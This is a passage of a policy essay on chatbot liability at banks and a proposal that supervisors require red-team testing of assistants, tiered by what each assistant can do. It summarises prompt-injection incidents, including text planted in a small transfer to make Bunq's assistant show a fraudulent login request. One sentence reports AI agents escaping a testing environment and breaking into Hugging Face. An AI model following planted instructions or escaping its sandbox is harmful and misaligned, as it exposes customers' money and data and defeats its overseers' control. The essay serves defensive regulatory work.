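Many disputes will be less clear-cut than the Chevrolet case. In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot offered to buy back a customer's car for $27,162.79, which matched his loan balance, according to OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026). The customer had used no tricks and said he didn't know he was talking to AI. The dealership valued the car at about $20,000 and withdrew the offer. It reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it, according to Carscoops. As a result, no court decided whether the offer was binding.

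Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a customer of a small British business who reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to increase a discount, which reached 80%. The customer then placed an order worth over £8,000, and the business cancelled it and refunded the deposit. The only evidence is a Reddit post. If the account is accurate, the customer haggled as people do with human sales staff, but the hour of pressure also suggests they knew the discount was not a normal offer.

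With a bank loan, the paperwork reduces the risk because the bank normally pays out only after the customer signs an agreement, which would show the 8% rate. An honest customer could more realistically claim what they lost by believing the chat. If they turned down a 5% loan from another lender, they would pay about $840 more in interest at 8%, well below the $2,170 the false promise seemed to be worth. The paperwork no longer provides this protection if the assistant can write the loan agreement itself.

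Helms and colleagues suggest telling customers expressly that the chatbot can't bind the company. This would help the bank against a contract claim, but it would not correct a false statement about the interest rate. The bank also needs the whole transcript, because the customer's screenshot shows an ordinary question and a clear answer but leaves out the instruction to agree with everything.

### The public record at banks

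As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a criminal stealing money by manipulating a bank's own LLM assistant. Security researchers found the two best-documented weaknesses in live bank assistants.

In one demonstration, Blue41 got a bank's AI assistant to show a fraudulent request to log in again. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) disclosed in April, in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, that the bank was Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attack needed a single transfer of €0.02. Bunq's assistant had guardrails, but the planted text looked like ordinary transaction data. Bunq then fixed the weakness, and the researchers helped confirm that the fix worked.

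The other is Positive Security's finding at the unnamed business bank. The researchers reported it on 13 July 2026 and had no reply until they wrote again two days later. The bank fixed the problem that afternoon.

Both accounts come from security firms with an interest in publicising such problems, but are detailed enough to be credible. Neither firm reported that criminals had used the weakness. Positive Security also noted that only people with a particular kind of business account could test the chatbot, so there may be few published findings partly because few outsiders have looked.

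Leal's test is weaker evidence about live assistants, because it used models set up to act as banking assistants. Leal also warned that many deployments lack the logs needed to reconstruct how a chatbot mishandled a complaint. Some banks may therefore have had incidents they can't now identify.

A case at Community Bank shows that an AI incident can become public quickly, though the case did not involve a customer assistant. On 5 May 2026 the bank learned that an unauthorized AI application had processed customers' information, including Social Security numbers, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its parent company judged the incident material two days later, citing the volume and sensitivity of the data, and disclosed it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 11 May. The disclosure duty applies only to companies that report to the SEC and only to material incidents, so a leak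 of a few dozen balances would probably not trigger it.

More evidence exists outside banking. In April 2026, researchers at Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract company data from AI agents built on Microsoft and Salesforce platforms, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Both companies issued patches. The public can learn little about failures in the banks' own assistants from reports about customers' AI agents.

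### Whether existing law is enough

Most of the law in these cases does not mention AI, which some lawyers see as an advantage. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply established agency law rather than wait for AI statutes, which may develop unevenly across states. The business chooses and controls the chatbot, so making the business pay for false promises puts the cost on the party best placed to prevent them. The Singapore Court of Appeal likewise thought that existing law could be "meaningfully adapted" to automated trading and that any fundamental redesign was a matter for legislators.

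Technology-neutral law also continues to apply as technology changes. The ban on deceptive practices, for example, needed no amendment to cover LLMs. UNCITRAL's guide to its model law treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so a bank can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. Banks that know they will have to pay for failures also have a reason to test their assistants, even if no specific rule requires it.

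Existing law produces sensible results on who pays in most of the examples here, and the hard ones depend on facts, such as what the customer knew. A special statute on chatbot promises would probably add little on that question.

Liability is less convincing as a way to get banks to find weaknesses before launch, because it encourages testing only if the bank expects to discover the failure and pay for it. An American bank may not have to pay when a customer taps "confirm" on a fraudulent request, and a bank may never find out that its assistant has revealed a scoring formula.

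Hsu's essay for the Systemic Risk Centre gives another reason for doubt. Before the 2008 crisis, banks and regulators treated very different securities as equally safe because they all had AAA ratings. Hsu thinks forcing AI into existing categories because it seems "close enough" risks a similar mistake. The business bank that misclassified Positive Security's report made a small mistake of this kind and corrected it only because the researchers explained the error.

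## Where supervisors should require red-team evidence

If liability doesn't give banks enough reason to look for weaknesses before launch, supervisors could require them to. As of 5 December 2026, banking regulators in the United States, the EU, Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Canada appear to have no rule that specifically requires banks to red-team their customer assistants. The proposals below are therefore about what the rules should be.

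Supervisors should require an independent red-team test before a bank launches an assistant that can pay other people. Before a bank launches an assistant that reads customers' records, they should require a smaller test, which the bank's own staff can run. They should not normally require a test for an assistant that only answers from public pages.

### Five ways to get the evidence

The options run from lightest to heaviest, and a supervisor can combine them.

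| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners ask for whatever exists | The bank hands over any tests it has run | A bank that has run none has nothing to hand over |
| A senior manager attests | A named executive signs a statement that the bank has tested the assistant and accepts the remaining risk | The executive may not understand the tests |
| Minimum test before launch | The supervisor lists the harms to test for, and the bank runs the test | The bank's own staff may not try very hard |
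| Independent test | People with no stake in the launch attack the assistant, usually from an outside firm | It costs more, and an outside firm may want repeat business |
| Supervisor runs the test | The supervisor's staff or contractors attack the assistant | Skilled testers are scarce, and a pass could look like official approval |

American banks already face the lightest option, through the OCC's framework and the state examiners' playbook. It also comes closest to the proposal by Harker, the former Philadelphia Fed president, that examiners use their existing tools. According to one American Banker column, examiners can be expected to ask each bank for its "unique monitoring and testing framework" for generative and agentic AI.

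This approach requires few resources, and examiners can adapt their questions as attacks change. But if a bank replies that it hasn't tested its assistant, the OCC's framework gives the examiner no standard to enforce. The examiner may also arrive a year after launch, when customers have already spent that year using an untested assistant.

An attestation makes one person responsible for asking for test results in time. New York's cybersecurity regulation already has a similar requirement. Each year, a company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign a statement that the company materially complied, or admit that it did not. An executive who had to sign for a payments assistant would probably want to see the test results first. But a signature adds little if the test was poor, so an attestation works best in addition to a required test.

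Supervisors could reserve their own tests for spot checks. They already oversee realistic attacks on banks' live systems through threat-led tests, but only at a few large institutions every few years. Rerunning 50 of a bank's recorded attacks would take much less work and would show whether the bank had reported them honestly.

### What a requirement would add

The main benefit of red teaming is that testers would find some failures before customers are harmed. Hsu wrote in the Systemic Risk Centre essay that identifying jailbreaks and hidden instructions requires red teaming. Ordinary monitoring also finds these attacks, but only after someone has used them.

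State attorneys general have made a related argument about AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and "backed by consistent performance benchmarks" (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). They wrote that AI labs might be able to prevent such harms on their own, but that "their incentives make it unlikely" they would act quickly or effectively enough (Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

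The letter is about developers of advanced AI, and only part of its argument applies to banks, which already have a good reason to prevent thefts they must refund. Requiring red-team evidence would help most with failures that harm customers rather than the bank, such as a leaked account balance.

Requiring red-team evidence would also help banks get information from suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House's science office that banks can struggle to obtain even part of the test results and other information they need about a supplier's AI model, especially when a smaller bank deals with a large AI company. A supplier can easily ignore one community bank, but it would lose much of the banking market if it refused to share results that every bank needed before launch. The association suggested that regulators explore a transparency requirement for suppliers and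 use their power to examine suppliers more often when one withholds information.

Many banks could share the results of one red-team test. A June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited an analysis that found nearly all major financial institutions share many critical cloud and cybersecurity services. If banks come to share chat products to the same degree, one test could find a flaw that affects them all.

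A weaker argument for requiring red-team evidence is that it would help supervisors compare banks. A supervisor with 30 summaries in the same format could notice that one bank's assistant follows planted instructions far more often than the others. The supervisor should define what counts as an attempt and a failure, because the comparison only works if every bank counts them the same way. Even then, a bank could look worse because its testers were more skilled or more diligent, so the supervisor should treat a surprising number as a reason to ask questions.

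A stated minimum for testing could even encourage some launches, because a cautious bank that doesn't know how much testing is enough may put off a useful product indefinitely. Senator Warner (2026) wrote to the Treasury secretary in June that a lack of regulatory clarity about AI agents "stifles innovation" and puts banks and their customers at risk. Warner asked the Treasury to bring interested groups together, not to require tests.

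### The case for a lighter touch

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve has argued against uniform requirements. In July, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, was consulting on sound practices for AI. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) said that lower-risk uses should receive "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch". She said controls should depend on what a bank uses AI for and whether that use is material. Practices that suit a large institution with complex applications may not suit a small one with simpler uses.

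Bowman's reasoning applies well to a chatbot that explains branch opening hours, because testing it takes skilled testers away from work on a payment tool. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobbying group, made a similar point about independent review, which it called increasingly burdensome as models multiply. It said the lowest-risk models don't necessarily need such a review before launch.

The association also objects that examiners may criticize a bank's governance of a model that has produced no harmful output. This objection is reasonable for a model that sorts internal documents, but less persuasive for an assistant that outsiders can attack, because it may have produced no harmful output only because nobody has tried to attack it yet.

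Fifteen Republican attorneys general had earlier urged the Treasury to avoid heavy-handed regulation, according to Orrick's *State AGs submit response to Treasury RFI on using AI in finance* (2024). Their letter, which the State of Tennessee published, cited Bank of America's Erica as an example of how chatbots could improve banking. But it described chatbots that answer questions and send alerts, so it offers little guidance on assistants that make payments.

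These arguments support testing some assistants less than others, but they don't justify leaving the riskiest ones untested. Bowman also called for "appropriate safeguards, especially for higher-risk applications" and invited comments on material risks that the board's report had missed. This falls short of endorsing compulsory tests, and Bowman might well find a fixed minimum too prescriptive, but software that can send a customer's savings to a stranger would be hard to classify as lower-risk.

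### Old results and rehearsed answers

A fair objection to requiring red-team evidence is that the tested system may have been changed or replaced by the time a supervisor reads the results. Regulators have signalled that AI changes too fast for definitive guidance, according to another American Banker opinion piece, and Bowman argued in May that supervisory guidance should be adaptable (ABA Banking Journal). A regulation that listed particular jailbreaks would be out of date within months.

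The regulation could name the harms a bank must test for and the changes that require a new test, and leave test methods to a separate technical note that the supervisor updates every six months. The bank usually knows when a result is out of date, because it has just replaced the LLM or added a tool.

If a full test costs $100,000, a bank that changes its LLM four times a year and retests each time would spend $400,000 annually. But most of the work in later tests can be automated, because the bank already has the invented accounts, the old attacks and the software that checks the payment log. Human testers can then concentrate on what changed.

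If a supervisor published a fixed test of 500 attacks, suppliers would train their models to resist those attacks, and within a year nearly every assistant might pass without being much safer. The supervisor should instead publish the harms to test for and the reporting format, and require testers to devise their own attacks and adapt them to the assistant's replies.

Testing every bank with the same small, secret set of attacks would make the results easier to compare. But each time a tester uses an attack, the supplier may keep a copy in its logs, so the supervisor would have to keep replacing them. This would make comparisons from one year to the next less reliable, but that seems acceptable.

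### Small banks and companies that aren't banks

The Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, highlighted Bowman's comments on proportionality in *Fed's Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026). The arithmetic supports proportionality. If an independent test costs $60,000, a bank with 10 million customers pays less than one cent per customer, while a bank with 15,000 customers pays $4.

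Small banks often buy a standard chat product, so the supplier could commission one independent test of the parts the banks share. Sixty banks splitting a $240,000 test would pay $4,000 each. Each bank would still need to check its own payment limits and access to records, but that is a much smaller job than testing the whole product.

Supervisors shouldn't exempt a bank from testing just because it is small. Its customers can lose as much money as a large bank's, and it has less capital to repay them. Basing the requirement on what the assistant can do is fairer. A small bank that can't afford the test can still offer an assistant without a payment tool.

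The Consumer Bankers Association complains that non-banks typically face scrutiny only for actual violations of the law. If only banks had to provide red-team evidence, a payments app could launch an untested assistant that does the same job as a bank's, and customers might move their money to it. The requirement should therefore depend on what the assistant can do, whoever runs it. In the United States, the federal banking agencies could not achieve this without action by Congress or the states that license these companies.

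### Findings that end up in court

A written record that testers stole money in 1 of 600 attempts would be useful to a customer's lawyer. Banks could respond by testing less or writing vague reports, which would leave supervisors without the evidence they need.

Hiring the testers through a law firm gives limited protection against disclosure in lawsuits. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, the bank's lawyers commissioned an investigation from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, largely because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A test that a regulation requires would probably be even harder to withhold from plaintiffs. American law lets a bank give privileged documents to its supervisor without losing the privilege, but an ordinary test report may never have been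 privileged.

Having no report does not necessarily protect the bank, because if thieves use a well-known attack to empty accounts, a customer's lawyer can ask why nobody tested for it. Legislators could reduce the incentive to write vague reports by barring plaintiffs from using the summary the bank sends its supervisor. Customers should still be able to obtain the underlying logs to prove what happened to them. This rule should not protect a bank that found a way for thieves to steal from customers and launched the assistant without fixing it.

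### Applying four criteria to the three assistants

Supervisors should base the amount of red-team evidence they require on whether the assistant can take actions, whether it can reach personal data, whether the bank can reverse the harm, and how many customers are exposed. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework uses several of the same considerations, including reversibility and customer impact, but the framework doesn't turn them into a testing requirement.

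The first three questions should determine the type of test. The number of customers can make a test compulsory or more demanding, but a low number shouldn't excuse a bank from testing an assistant that could empty someone's account.

| Question | Information assistant | Account assistant | Payments assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it act? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it reach personal data? | Only what people type | Yes | Yes |
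| Can the bank reverse the harm? | Usually, with a correction and compensation | Not once data has leaked | Often not, for instant payments |
| How many customers are exposed? | Anyone who relies on its answers | Every customer whose records it can reach | Every customer whose money it can move |
| What should the supervisor require? | Normally no test. Examiners ask for whatever exists. | A minimum test before launch, run by staff who did not build it | An independent test before launch, and an executive's attestation |

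Supervisors should not normally require a test for an information assistant, because someone who manipulates it into a false promise mostly harms the bank. But if the assistant has more than a million users a year and discusses charges, the supervisor should require the minimum test, because small losses to honest customers would add up. The million-user threshold is arbitrary, and a supervisor could reasonably choose another.

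For an account assistant, the minimum test should focus on trying to obtain another customer's records. The bank's own staff can run this test fairly reliably because software can confirm whether any data leaked. This leaves them less room to explain away a bad result than if someone had to judge whether a reply was misleading. An outside firm should run the test if the assistant can access more than a million customers' records.

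The payments assistant needs independent testers because the attacker can make money, may never have to log in and can repeat whatever works. Uncertainty about refunds makes the harm harder to reverse. *AI agents raise new questions around liability*, from Rep. Foster's office, quotes a lawmaker who asked whether there was enough legal certainty about what happens "when a payment goes off the rails" because of an agent.

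A low payment limit is a useful control but shouldn't remove the need for a test. With a limit of £50, an attack that worked once on each of two million customers could still take £100 million. But if the assistant can only move money between a customer's own accounts, the bank can usually reverse a mistake, and the account assistant's test should be enough.

The supervisor should require the bank to fix and retest any weakness that let testers complete a theft or obtain another customer's records. For less serious failures, the executive can decide whether to accept the risk and explain why. The supervisor shouldn't set a maximum attack success rate, because the rate depends too much on who attacks.

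This requirement would be fairly easy to introduce now, since few banks have payments assistants. If supervisors wait until most banks have one, they will have to ask for tests of products that millions of people already depend on.

### When the bank should test again

A new test should follow any of these events:

- The bank or its supplier replaces the LLM.
- The assistant gets a new tool, or an existing tool gets wider permissions.
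- The assistant starts reading a new source of text that outsiders can write, such as uploaded PDFs.
- The bank removes or weakens a guardrail, access check or payment limit.
- Someone finds an attack that works on this assistant or a closely similar one.
- Twelve months pass without a full test.

The scope of the test should match the size of the change. If the bank adds PDF uploads, testers can concentrate on text planted in PDFs. Rewording the greeting needs no new test. The bank should release urgent security fixes first and test them within about ten working days.

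If a supplier changes the model without telling the bank, the bank's duty to retest should start when it notices the change or reasonably should have noticed it.

### What to send and what to keep confidential

For a payments assistant, the bank should send the supervisor a one-page summary of the tests and the executive's signed statement 30 days before launch. The bank could launch after 30 days unless the supervisor objected, but silence would not count as approval. For an account assistant, the bank could keep the summary ready for examiners. In both cases, the supervisor should be able to ask for the transcripts, logs and attack set.

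The wording of working attacks and the details of the guardrails should stay confidential because criminals could use both. The success rates of attacks on an individual bank should also stay private. Customers could easily misread them, thieves could use them to choose a target, and a bank that knew they would become public would have a reason to hire less rigorous testers.

If one bank finds a serious flaw in a shared chat product, the supervisor should warn the supplier and the other banks that use it, without naming the bank that reported it. The Consumer Bankers Association has asked regulators to let banks share supervisory information with their suppliers where necessary. That would help because a supplier can't fix a weakness if the bank isn't allowed to tell it what the examiner found.

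The public should get an annual summary of the number of tests, the common weaknesses and the time banks took to fix them. The attorneys general want investigations of AI incidents to produce public findings, and the same should apply when an attack on a bank's assistant causes serious harm. The supervisor can publish those findings once the bank has fixed the weakness.

Passing a test should not exempt a bank from consumer law. A tested assistant can still mislead customers, and the bank should still have to compensate them when it does. In December 2025, 64 advocacy groups opposed a bill to create sandboxes for financial companies using AI, saying the bill would let firms ignore the law (Americans for Financial Reform, *More than 60 Civil Rights, Consumer, Labor, Technology Organizations Oppose Legislation*, 2025).

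### How a requirement could start

The American agencies would need a binding regulation or an enforceable standard, because guidance alone can't compel a test. They could use the request for information that the OCC and the other agencies promised in April to ask banks what tests they already run and what these cost. They could then try out the reporting format for a year at a few banks with payments assistants, without penalties for poor results. If examiners learned nothing new from the summaries, the agencies could drop the idea before it reached smaller banks.
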